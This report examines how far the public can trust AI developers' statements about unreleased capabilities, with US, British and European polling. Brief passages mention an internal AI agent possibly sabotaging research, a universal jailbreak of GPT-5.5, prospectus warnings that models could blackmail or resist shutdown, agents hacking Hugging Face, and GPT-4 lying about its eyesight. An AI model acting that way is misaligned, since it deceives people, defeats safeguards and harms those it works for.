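# Public trust in what AI developers say about coming capabilities

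## What do AI developers tell the public about capabilities still to come?

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each is likely, at any given time, to have models that only its own staff can use. Advance disclosure is any statement a company makes about capabilities that the public cannot yet use or test, whether in models it already has or in ones it expects to build. Examples include a chief executive's forecast, a table of test scores for an unreleased model, and a sentence in a share prospectus. Legislators, journalists and people choosing a career rely on such statements, even though the companies that make them usually have something to sell.

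### Why outsiders have to take a developer's word

A developer tests a new model, and often uses it for the company's own coding and research, before anyone outside can try it. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*, this internal period lasts months for the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some of the delay is for safety testing. Some is for commercial reasons, because a model that can do a software engineer's work may be worth more to its developer as an in-house tool than as a product competitors can buy.

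This matters because an unreleased model can still do harm, according to *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Before launch, thieves can steal a model, employees can misuse it, and an AI agent used inside the company could sabotage the research it is meant to help with. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on companies' internal use of unreleased models, found that governance of this use appeared to be absent. California and the European Union have since adopted rules that touch on the practice, but *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither set specifies what a developer must reveal about its internal models.

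Developers know facts about coming capabilities that the public cannot observe, a situation called information asymmetry. *How useful is the information you get*, a post by Buck and Anders on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimates the size of this gap. Buck asked how many months ahead a crystal ball would have to see to be as useful as the private information that comes with a job at a frontier developer. Buck's answer was about 2.5 months, close to the median guess of the company staff Buck had asked. This is only one person's estimate, and Buck hears a lot of industry gossip, so most people are presumably further behind. The gap has also been wider in the past. OpenAI finished the main stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. Competition has since pushed companies to release sooner, though Buck and Anders expect more secrecy if one company pulls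 well ahead and feels less pressure to sell its best models.

Outsiders can miss much of a developer's progress, as METR's study of Anthropic's internal data showed in November 2026. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observed that someone who plotted only the public models could still argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed. That argument fails once the internal models are included, but outsiders could not have plotted those models themselves. The benchmark estimate is uncertain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports a main figure of 1.9 times the earlier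 rate, and anything from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about task difficulty. Readers also can't fully retrace METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

### Where the statements appear

Executives often address the public directly. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first, very large stage of training. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduced the passage for readers of the forum LessWrong. In it Amodei gives the dates, November to January, and says the aim was to improve security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its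 developers intend. He does not describe there what the next model will be able to do. Outsiders cannot confirm when the training run would otherwise have begun, so Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, attributed to Amodei the assurance that no security incident caused the delay.

Developers sometimes announce a model without releasing it to the public, as Anthropic had done with Claude Mythos by April 2026. According to Buck and Anders, the company published test results a month after it began using the model internally. In such announcements, the company chooses which scores to publish, and only organisations it gives access to the model can try to reproduce them.

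A model that goes on sale usually comes with a system card, in which the developer describes the model's tests, abilities and risks. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* compares these cards to product labels, except that companies publish them voluntarily. The developer chooses how much of each test to describe. In the card for GPT-4, from March 2023, OpenAI left out the human instructions behind the card's most repeated anecdote. Developers are often vague about outside testing too. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* notes that, for many models, no one has disclosed how long external evaluators had access.

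System cards are easier to check than essays because anyone can try the model once it is released and compare. Claims about safeguards are harder to check this way. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting round the model's protections, in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not verify the final version. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), this left the public with only OpenAI's word.

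Unlike system cards, risk reports can cover models that the company has not released. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on such models and another on what the company redacts. Outsiders can check a report like this only on terms the company accepts. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto their review but did neither.

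A safety framework sets out what a company promises to do if its models reach a certain level. The developer writes the conditions, takes the measurements and decides whether the conditions have been met. Anthropic's framework, in the version effective from July 2026, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and automation by AI is a plausible cause. In early November Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it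 expected from future models. The rule was public, but the measurements were inside the company, so for a while two informed parties could disagree about whether the threshold had been met.

AI developers also describe coming capabilities to investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, is dated 26 October. Two readers described it quite differently. The Register, quoted in Tsai's *Anthropic S-1* (2026), led with Anthropic's warnings that its models could blackmail people, resist shutdown or create "existential risks". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), found that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and played the danger down, while making recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models, its core business plan. Both descriptions can be accurate,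 since a prospectus is supposed to list what might go wrong, and a long list gives readers little idea of how likely each item is. The cover page carries the standard notice that no regulator has passed judgment on the document's accuracy or adequacy. But investors can sue over a material misstatement in a registration statement, which gives a company a reason for care that it does not have when its chief executive writes an essay.

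AI developers tell governments some things that they do not tell the public. Transformer reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had briefed government agencies and allied intelligence partners on a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber. Company staff prepare such briefings, and the public learns at most that they took place. Even when a developer later makes a public statement, it can leave out important details. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI reported weaknesses in internet cryptography to the US government, then announced them on 5 December without disclosing their methods. Officials may be able to test what they are told, but everyone else has to trust both the officials and the company.

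Employees also speak for themselves. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 people who work at AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools for slowing automated AI development. Readers of the letter cannot see what the signatories have seen. Buck and Anders say that in private, their contacts in AI safety usually share only what an employer would approve of, while other researchers occasionally let slip something that looks like a real commercial secret.

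### Competence, honesty and conduct

Source credibility is how believable a speaker is. It depends on whether listeners think the speaker knows the subject and whether they think the speaker is telling the truth about it. With AI developers, people also judge whether the company will behave well with what it has built, because the company is the one that will act. Pollsters who ask only whether someone trusts AI companies get a single answer covering all three judgements, and commentators often switch between them within a paragraph.

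People can doubt what a developer says about its AI without doubting its expertise, as a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, shows. Speaking about Mythos in April 2026, in comments that Transformer collected, Altman said that "fear-based marketing" was an effective way to justify keeping AI in the hands of a few. He compared it to announcing that you have built a bomb, that you are about to drop it on people, and that you will sell them a shelter for $100 million. Altman runs Anthropic's main rival, so he is not a neutral critic. But a listener who accepts his comparison can still believe that the builder knows what a bomb does, while doubting whether the builder is describing it honestly, given the price of the shelters, and whether anyone who would make such an offer should have a bomb at all.

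Someone can also think a chief executive is sincere but wrong. Insiders do misjudge their own field. According to Buck and Anders, the success of ChatGPT seems to have surprised even the people who had worked on it, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 was much better than most staff at American companies seem to have expected. Access to the data doesn't settle everything either. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were quite uncertain what to make of it.

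Each judgement therefore needs its own evidence. Comparing a company's forecasts with later events helps show how competent it is. Comparing what it told the public with what it believed at the time helps show whether it is honest, though outsiders can seldom do this. Its conduct can be judged by whether it keeps its promises when doing so is expensive.

### Overstating, understating and silence

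A developer can mislead by making a capability sound greater than it is, and the anecdote in GPT-4's system card is a fairly clear example. In the familiar version, GPT-4 could not solve a captcha, the visual puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, so it hired a person through the site TaskRabbit and claimed to have a vision impairment when the worker asked if it was a robot. The historian Yuval Noah Harari retold the story on television as evidence that AI can manipulate people. Quanta Magazine checked the transcripts and found that the researchers had told the model to hire a human, given it a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a credit card, and reminded it of the plan when it lost track. The model did produce the lie about its eyesight, but it did not come up with the scheme, and a reader of the card had no way to know that.

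Developers can also understate capabilities, and Anthropic's August risk report is a debatable example. In the published version, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's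 public sentence matched its best guess, so calling it false would go too far, but it omitted the company's uncertainty, which mattered because the threshold is a doubling.

Developers sometimes say nothing about a coming capability. Rumours of an OpenAI project known as Q* date from at least November 2023, and OpenAI released the result, a model called o1, in September 2024. Buck and Anders say the company kept a large advance secret for those ten months. o1 had learned to work through problems in written steps before answering, a technique they consider very important for both safety and capability. Safety researchers outside OpenAI therefore lost time they could have spent studying it. Omissions are also harder to detect than exaggerations, because people can test an inflated claim when the product arrives but may never learn what a company decided not to mention. Mowshowitz, in a generally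 warm review of the August report, *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised Anthropic for revealing alarming things it did not have to reveal, but made the praise conditional on the company not "silently omitting the worst of it".

Developers sometimes have good reasons to withhold information. Charnock and colleagues note that details of safeguards could help someone evade them, and that if one company revealed it had shifted a lot of computing power to internal research, its rivals could feel pushed to do the same. METR compares disclosing capabilities to disclosing software flaws, which a responsible finder does not announce immediately. It says a developer may delay disclosing a capability, but should publish beforehand its policy for deciding when to disclose.

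## How far do people trust AI developers?

Most Americans have little trust in the companies that build AI or in the people who run them. In surveys from late 2025 and 2026, the share expressing at least some trust ranged from about one in seven to one in three, depending on the question. Britons seem wary too. No major pollster appears to have asked people directly whether they expect developers to tell them what capabilities are coming. The closest evidence comes from questions about general trust in developers and about their openness, conduct and motives.

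### What Americans think of the companies and their leaders

In September 2026, Quinnipiac University asked 1,202 American adults how much they trusted the leaders of AI companies. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 74% had little or no trust in them (45% had none at all and 29% had "not so much"), while 21% had some and 3% had a lot.

Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) mentions a run of security breaches before the interviews, including one in July in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. These breaches may have lowered the trust figure. President Trump's announcement that AI companies had agreed to police themselves on safety cannot have raised it, because it came two days after the interviews ended.

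An earlier Quinnipiac University Poll, from March, found that 76% of Americans thought businesses were not doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI, while 12% thought they were. But "businesses" includes banks with chatbots and shops that screen job applicants by computer, as well as the few companies that build frontier models.

Anthropic Public Record, which Anthropic paid for and plans to repeat, is the largest survey. Its first results, published in June 2026, come from a sample of 51,993 people (Anthropic, 2026). Only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed in the survey. The figure was 19% for state and local government, 20% each for the federal government and international bodies, and 43% for independent experts.

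Anthropic calculated its percentages from everyone who was asked, including people who said they didn't know or skipped the question, so the other 85% do not necessarily distrust AI companies. Fewer than half of those asked trusted even the experts. The ranking of the institutions is therefore more informative than any single percentage, and AI companies ranked last.

Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that more people expressed distrust than trust in AI companies, news organisations and every other institution it asked about. Trust exceeded distrust only when people were asked about themselves, their family or their friends. Some of the distrust of AI developers is probably distrust of large organisations in general.

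Pew and Gallup asked about companies' conduct. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) found that 33% of adults had at least some confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, while 59% had not too much confidence or none. Gallup's survey with Bentley University, *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), found that 27% trusted businesses a lot or some to use AI responsibly.

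| Pollster and sponsor | Fieldwork | Sample and margin of error | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, for the university | 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 adults, ±3.5 points | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 24% a lot or some, 74% not so much or none |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, for the university | 19–23 March 2026 | 1,397 adults, ±3.3 points | Whether businesses are transparent enough about their use of AI | 12% enough, 76% not enough |
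| Pew Research Center, for itself | 17–23 February 2026 | 5,119 adults, ±1.6 points | Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 33% at least some, 59% not too much or none |
| YouGov, for Anthropic | 1 November–11 December 2025 | 51,993 people aged 16 and over, ±0.6 points | Trust in AI companies to make decisions about AI | 15% trust them |
| Gallup, with Bentley University | 2026 | Not given in Gallup's article | Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly | 27% a lot or some |

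Pew also found that people had less confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively than they had in the companies. Only 25% had at least some confidence in the government, and 67% had little or none. Anthropic's respondents, however, put AI companies slightly below the federal government. The wording may explain the difference. Pew asked how well each side would do its own job, and its "U.S. companies" include many that people know and like. Anthropic asked who people trust to make the decisions. Someone can think that companies are better at building AI than officials are at regulating it, and still not want the companies to decide.

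### What people think the companies want

From 13 to 15 May 2026, YouGov surveyed 2,064 American adults for CBS News (2026), with a margin of error of 2.7 points. It asked four yes-or-no questions about whether AI companies and developers "are trying to encourage AI's use to" do a particular thing. Seventy-eight per cent said the companies wanted to give themselves more power, and the same share said the companies wanted to replace human workers. Seventy-one per cent said the companies wanted to make scientific and medical advances, and 68% said they wanted to make tasks easier for people.

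CBS did not publish how many of the Americans it surveyed think the companies are after both power and scientific progress. The two shares add up to 149%, so at least 49% of respondents must have said yes to both, and the overlap could be as high as 71%.

An AI company can want both scientific advances and power, just as a drug company can want both to cure a disease and to get rich from the cure. A company that is trying to make scientific advances may well have made one, so what it says about a coming model could be true. But if it also wants power, it has a reason to choose which advances to talk about and which problems to leave out. A person who believes it has both motives could reasonably accept much of what it announces and still doubt that it has disclosed everything important.

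The poll only partly supports this reading. CBS asked what the companies are trying to do, not whether they will succeed or whether they tell the truth about it. People also tend to agree with statements pollsters put to them, and here at least two-thirds agreed with each of the four. CBS News called power and replacing workers "top motives". More people agreed with those two than with the others, but respondents didn't rank the motives, so the poll doesn't show how much weight they gave to each.

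### Age, party and use

Young adults have become less trusting of businesses that use AI. Gallup found that the share of 18- to 29-year-olds with at least some trust fell from 30% in 2025 to 20% in 2026, while the share with none rose from 29% to 41%. Yet young people are more willing than older people to trust the technology. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 26% of Generation Z (adults born from 1997 onwards) said they could trust information from AI most or almost all of the time, compared with 15% of baby boomers and 6% of adults born before 1946. The two polls used different questions, but they suggest that people can trust a product without trusting the business behind it.

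Young adults are not the most suspicious age group on every question. In the CBS poll, 71% of adults under 30 said that AI companies wanted more power, compared with 79% of those aged 65 and over. Adults under 30 were also less likely to say that the companies had scientific aims (65% compared with 79%), so they may simply have been less inclined to answer yes.

People who use AI heavily are more trusting. Anthropic looked separately at people who used it every day both at work and in their personal lives, about 6% of Americans in late 2025. They trusted every institution, including AI companies, more than the general public did. Still, 74% of them thought government should be involved in developing and regulating AI, compared with 71% of the general public.

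People who already trusted AI companies may have been quicker to take up their products, so daily users' greater trust may not come from familiarity. Anthropic says that daily users' milder worries about AI probably reflect the outlook of early adopters. Daily users also tend to be young, and their views are unusual for their age, given what Gallup found about young adults in general.

Following the same people over time would help to settle whether people grow more trusting of AI developers after they begin to use AI heavily, or were more trusting to start with. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center already has a suitable survey. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers interviewed the same 1,241 people in early spring and summer 2026. In the summer, 29% of heavy users expected AI's effect on the United States over the next ten years to be negative, compared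 with 54% of people who had not used it in the past month. The centre's published AI questions do not include trust in developers, so it would need to add one to study how trust changes with use.

Party affects trust in AI developers less than it affects trust in many American institutions. Republicans were the most trusting group in Gallup's survey, at 35%, down from 41% a year earlier. In the CBS poll, large majorities in both parties thought AI companies wanted scientific and medical advances (79% of Republicans and 70% of Democrats) and also that they wanted power (75% of Republicans and 83% of Democrats).

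The partisan gap may be growing for individual companies. John Gerzema, chief executive of the pollster Harris, told Axios (2026) that the reputation of every AI firm in Harris's annual survey except Anthropic had shifted to the right. An average for "AI companies" can hide these shifts, because Republicans and Democrats may have different firms in mind when they answer.

### Britain, the rest of Europe and Asia

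British opinion looks similar to American opinion, as far as the questions can be compared. Most Britons view AI firms negatively, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*, though tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reports that three in five are not fans of the AI giants. But people may dislike AI firms because of jobs or electricity prices and have no view on whether the firms' announcements are accurate.

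For the rest of Europe, most of the evidence is about AI itself or business in general rather than AI developers. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports a survey of nearly 14,000 people in nine countries by the pollster Mandate. In it, 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI's effects on society were already negative, compared with 35% of people in the continental European countries. Continental Europeans may think better of the technology without thinking better of its makers. Lahiri (2026) reviewed surveys from both sides of the Atlantic in *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* and found that distrust extended well beyond AI to the executives promoting it.

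Companies may not realise how wary the public is. In a survey that Opinium ran in five European countries for Hotwire, a technology consultancy, 46% of the public felt positive about businesses using new technology, while 79% of businesses believed that the public was trusting (Euronews, 2025). These businesses were not specifically AI developers, but a company that overestimates public trust has less reason to try to earn it.

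Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on several surveys covering more than 30 countries, describes Southeast Asian countries as consistently the most optimistic about AI. People there also have the most trust in their own governments to regulate it. Someone may feel relaxed about a company because they expect the government to control it, so these findings are weak evidence of trust in developers. They are even weaker evidence about China, which is outside the region and has a large AI industry of its own. Quinnipiac, Pew, Gallup and Anthropic interviewed only Americans, so a fair comparison with China would need a survey that asked people there the same question about AI companies.

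### Whether trust has fallen

Trust in AI companies was already low in 2024, and American polls show no collapse since then. Pew asked about companies' responsibility with AI in August 2024 and again in February 2026, and the share giving each answer changed by no more than two points, while the share of Americans who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 40% to 48%.

Quinnipiac's transparency figure was also about the same in March 2026 as in April 2025, even though the share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. Gallup, however, found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 2023 to 2025, when it reached 31%, and then slipped to 27%, still above the 2023 and 2024 levels.

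A four-point drop may be partly chance, and it is hard to say how much without a sample size. The Annenberg surveys, with about 1,300 people in each round, offer a rough guide. Between spring and summer 2026, the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country fell by 2.4 points. The centre's 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 7.2 to a rise of 2.4, so there may have been no real change. Opposition to local data centres rose by 11.8 points, and the interval for that change was far from including zero. In surveys of that size, a shift of under five points is weak evidence of a real change. Gallup's ten-point drop among young adults is larger, but it comes from a smaller group, whose results vary more by chance.

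Almost all of these comparisons end before the summer of 2026. Quinnipiac's September release doesn't compare its figure for AI leaders with an earlier one, so it can't show whether that summer's breaches made people less trusting.

### How the method changes the number

Trust figures depend heavily on whether people who express "some" trust or confidence are counted as trusting. In Pew's survey, 8% of Americans had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence in companies, and another 25% had "some". That result could accurately be reported as 8% being confident or 33% having at least some confidence. Quinnipiac and Gallup count "some" as trust. Without it, Quinnipiac's figure for trust in AI leaders would fall from 24% to 3%.

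People may also give an opinion of AI company leaders as a group without having a particular person in mind. Only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer about these leaders as a group. But when Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns against the power of big technology firms, commissioned a poll on individual executives, 44% had no opinion of Sam Altman or didn't know, while 26% viewed him favourably and 30% unfavourably. Only 18% had no opinion of Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who has been famous for much longer.

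Some people always choose "don't know" when a poll offers it, as the Tech Oversight poll did. But only 6% chose "not sure" when Pew offered it in its question about companies, so the option alone probably doesn't account for the 44%. Many Americans seem to distrust AI leaders as a group without having a view of the head of the best-known AI company. Their distrust therefore probably doesn't come from closely comparing what particular executives said with what later happened.

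Pollsters also find their respondents in different ways. Quinnipiac's interviewers call randomly generated phone numbers, so in principle anyone with a phone could be chosen. Anthropic and CBS used YouGov's online panel, whose members have signed up to take surveys, and weighted the answers to match the population. Verian (2026), a British research firm, recruits its online panel only from addresses drawn from the Royal Mail's master list. This costs more but usually gives a better sample than a panel any adult can join.

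The published margin of error does not account for selection bias in who joined the panel, as CBS acknowledges. CBS calculates the margin as 100 × √((1 + CV²)/n), where n is the number of respondents and CV measures how unequal their weights are. A poll that has to count some people much more than others is less precise. With 2,064 respondents and a CV of about 0.8, the formula gives about 2.8 points, close to the published 2.7. If AI enthusiasts were twice as likely to join the panel, and weighting by age or education did not correct for it, the margin would be the same.

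The same applies to Anthropic's margin of 0.6 points. Surveying 52,000 people removes most of the chance error and allows comparisons between states, but it does not remove bias in who joins the panel. People who like filling in online surveys plausibly also use AI more than average. If so, the true share of Americans who trust AI companies would be below 15%, because heavy users are more trusting. The bias could also run in the other direction.

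Random selection has its own weakness, because most people decline to take part. *July 2026 Methodology* (2026), from AP-NORC, the polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, reports a cumulative response rate of 7.4%. About a quarter of the people approached had joined the panel, and about 30% of the panel members invited completed the survey. The margin of error was 3.7 points overall, but 5.4 for Democrats and 6.0 for Republicans. A gap between the parties would therefore have to be about eight points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Several of the differences between groups reported in the news are smaller than that.

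Sponsors affect results mainly through the questions they choose. After its questions about executives, Tech Oversight asked about a White House dinner for technology leaders and offered "undue influence on policymakers" as a possible view of such events. The question is fair, but a company would probably have asked a different one.

Anthropic's survey is harder to judge. An AI company that wanted to flatter itself would be unlikely to publish a result that put AI companies last, which is a reason to believe it. But Anthropic presented the findings alongside its own policy proposals, including mandatory independent safety testing and legal powers for government to block dangerous models. Low public trust in the industry supports those proposals, and it may help a company that wants to be known as the responsible one. The result also agrees with polls that Anthropic did not pay for, which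 is a better reason to trust it than anything inferred from Anthropic's motives.

### Whether people expect to hear what is coming

Quinnipiac, Pew, Gallup, Annenberg, CBS and Anthropic have not published a question on whether developers will tell the public about coming capabilities. Such a question may still exist. Pew and CBS both note that they have held some questions back for later release. *What does the public think about AI*, a review from the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that few people have tried to bring together the many scattered surveys, so a smaller study could easily have gone unnoticed.

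The closest evidence comes from a poll by the public relations firm Edelman, which Fortune (2025) published. People trusted "someone like me" about twice as much as a chief executive or government leader to tell the truth about AI. But the finding covers chief executives in general, not just those of AI developers, and it appeared in advice to employers on how to talk to their staff. Edelman advises companies on communication, so it has an interest in finding that they need to communicate better.

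Questions about general trust are useful up to a point. In November 2026, YouGov asked Americans, "How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies?" The answers don't distinguish people who think executives lie from people who think they are reckless. Quinnipiac's question on trust in leaders has the same limitation.

The 45% of Americans who told Quinnipiac they had no trust at all in AI leaders probably don't expect those leaders to volunteer bad news. But they may still expect a company to announce an impressive model, because the company gains from doing so. General distrust is therefore better evidence that people expect silence about problems than that they expect silence about new abilities.

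Quinnipiac's transparency question is closer to the subject because it is about openness, but it is about "businesses" and their "use of AI". Someone annoyed that a bank did not label its chatbot may never have thought about unreleased models. Still, few people are likely to make an exception for AI developers, given how badly those companies did in Anthropic's list. A majority would probably also say that developers are not open enough, although the 76% figure does not measure that opinion.

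Questions about responsible behaviour are the weakest substitute for asking whether people believe what developers say about coming capabilities. A responsible developer may sometimes keep a discovery quiet, so someone with complete confidence in its conduct might expect to hear nothing about it. Questions about control have a similar limit. In *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence* (September 2026), YouGov asked Britons how much confidence they had in AI companies "to be able to control their models" and to stop people using them to hack confidential data. This is mostly a question about ability, and a company could control its models very well while being very secretive about them.

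A direct test would need at least two questions. One could ask how likely an AI company with a far more capable model than any on the market would be to tell the public within, say, three months. The other could ask the same about a company that had found a serious danger in one of its models. If people expected to hear about the model but not the danger, their distrust would be about selective disclosure, whereas if they expected to hear about neither, it would be about secrecy in general. A pollster could also name a particular company to half the sample and say only "an AI company" to the rest, to find out whether people trust that company more than the industry as a whole.

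## Do people accept that AI progress is unprecedented?

People who call AI progress "unprecedented" and people who deny it often don't say what they are comparing it with. The word can mean that AI has reached a level of ability no machine had reached before. It can mean that AI is improving or spreading faster than earlier technologies such as electricity or the internet did. Or it can mean that AI is now improving faster than its own past trend.

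AI progress could be unprecedented in the level it has reached, in its pace compared with earlier technologies, or in a break from its own trend, and any of these can be true without the others. AI could set a record with every release while its progress slows. It could outpace electricity for decades while following a steady trend, or double its own pace and still change daily life more slowly than the mobile phone did. A record test score is therefore evidence only about the level. Comparing AI with earlier technologies also requires figures for those technologies, and detecting a break in trend requires comparable measurements over several years.

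### What people say about the pace

In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans how the pace of AI development compared with what they had expected. Fifty-one percent said it was faster, 38% said it was about as fast and 8% said it was not as fast. Women were more likely than men to say it was faster (56% to 45%), but age made little difference, with Generation Z and baby boomers both at 54%.

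The answers depend on what people expected, which Quinnipiac did not ask. Someone who expected a revolution and thinks one has arrived would be in the 38%, because progress matched their expectations. The 51% would include someone who expected no progress and has noticed only a minor improvement.

Most Americans tell other pollsters that AI is moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63% in February, with 19% saying the pace was about right and 2% too slow. A YouGov poll for The Economist in May found 71%, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). An AP-NORC poll in October found 64% saying too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). The similar figures for February and October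 don't prove that opinion didn't change between them, because Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16% did.

People who say AI is moving "too fast" are expressing a view about what ought to happen. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he worried most about machines taking jobs, including his own. Even slow, entirely predictable progress in self-driving trucks could be too fast for him. An enthusiast might believe that AI progress is unprecedented and still say the pace is about right.

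Democrats and Republicans seem to disagree more about whether the speed of AI development is acceptable than about whether it has surprised them. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. In Quinnipiac's poll, 58% of Democrats and 51% of Republicans said it was moving faster than they had expected. The polls are seven months apart, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the two questions measure different things.

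### AI beside the telephone and the internet

A few surveys compare AI with earlier inventions. In Gallup's *AI: Major Threat or Just the Next Tech Thing?*, from June 2025, majorities of Americans expected AI to have a bigger effect on society than robotics (66%), the smartphone (59%), the computer (57%), the internet (56%) or the telephone (52%). Gallup reported no comparison with electricity. Respondents were predicting the size of AI's eventual effect, and could have expected it to take fifty years.

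Gallup also asked people to choose between two descriptions of AI, and they split 49% to 49%. In one, AI is "just the latest in a long line of technological advancements" that people will learn to use to improve their lives. In the other, it is "very different from the technological advancements that came before" and a threat to humans and society. Each description combines a claim about how new AI is with a claim about whether it is harmful, so neither fits someone who thinks AI is entirely new and wonderful, or ordinary and harmful. The 49% who chose the second description is therefore not the share of Americans who consider AI unprecedented.

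*Most American voters have favorable view of AI* (Barrab, 2026) reports a July 2026 HarrisX poll of 2,011 registered voters, in which 71% said they believed AI was the start of a new industrial revolution. Calling AI a new industrial revolution is a strong claim about its size, but it also implies that something like it has happened before.

Americans think less of AI's effect on society so far than of earlier technologies' effects. YouGov (2026) asked them in February and March which technologies had been good for society. 77% said computers had, 65% the internet, 61% smartphones and 56% television. Only 29% said AI had, and 43% said its effect had been negative. People have had decades to judge the older technologies, so these figures aren't a fair test of how fast people think AI is changing things. To test that, a pollster would have to ask people who remember the internet's first few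 years whether AI has changed their lives more over the same length of time.

### Modest usefulness and insiders' alarm

In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, published that week, tried to explain why such warnings puzzle so many people. It described a mid-career manager who uses AI mostly as a search engine and to improve emails, and finds it sometimes delightful and sometimes unimpressive. It also described an Anthropic data scientist who watches models improve all day and spends evenings discussing whether they will cure cancer or destroy humanity. According to Axios, AI companies struggle to address both audiences. When they say that today's AI will transform people's lives, many people don't see why, given their own experience. When they say that future AI will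 be far more powerful, people ask why the companies are racing to build it.

The polls support Axios's description of the manager. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 21% of Americans said AI affected their daily lives a lot, while 47% said it affected them only a little or not at all. YouGov found that 30% thought AI had been good for their own lives and 26% thought it had been bad.

According to Axios, part of the explanation is that company staff work with models weeks before the public sees them and have early data on future models months ahead. That is true, but it can't be the whole explanation. Buck, who works in AI safety, estimated that a job at a frontier developer gives someone about two and a half months of foresight. That lead is too short to explain why some people see a clever search engine and others see a threat to civilisation. The manager and the data scientist are also judging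 different things. One is asking how useful AI is now for a particular job, and the other where the trend leads. They could agree on every fact about current models and still disagree about how alarmed to be.

People who use AI more often are less likely to see it as novel, which may surprise developers. Gallup found that 71% of daily users of generative AI called it just another technological advance, compared with 35% of people who never used it. Frequent use may make AI seem ordinary, or people who were already relaxed about AI may have started using it first and chosen that description because it was the optimistic one.

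Wider use of AI has so far not brought the acceptance that Gallup suggested might follow. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that between April and November 2025 the share of Americans using AI daily in their personal lives rose from 14% to 21%, and the share never using it fell from 51% to 38%. Over roughly the same period, Quinnipiac recorded an 11-point rise in the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

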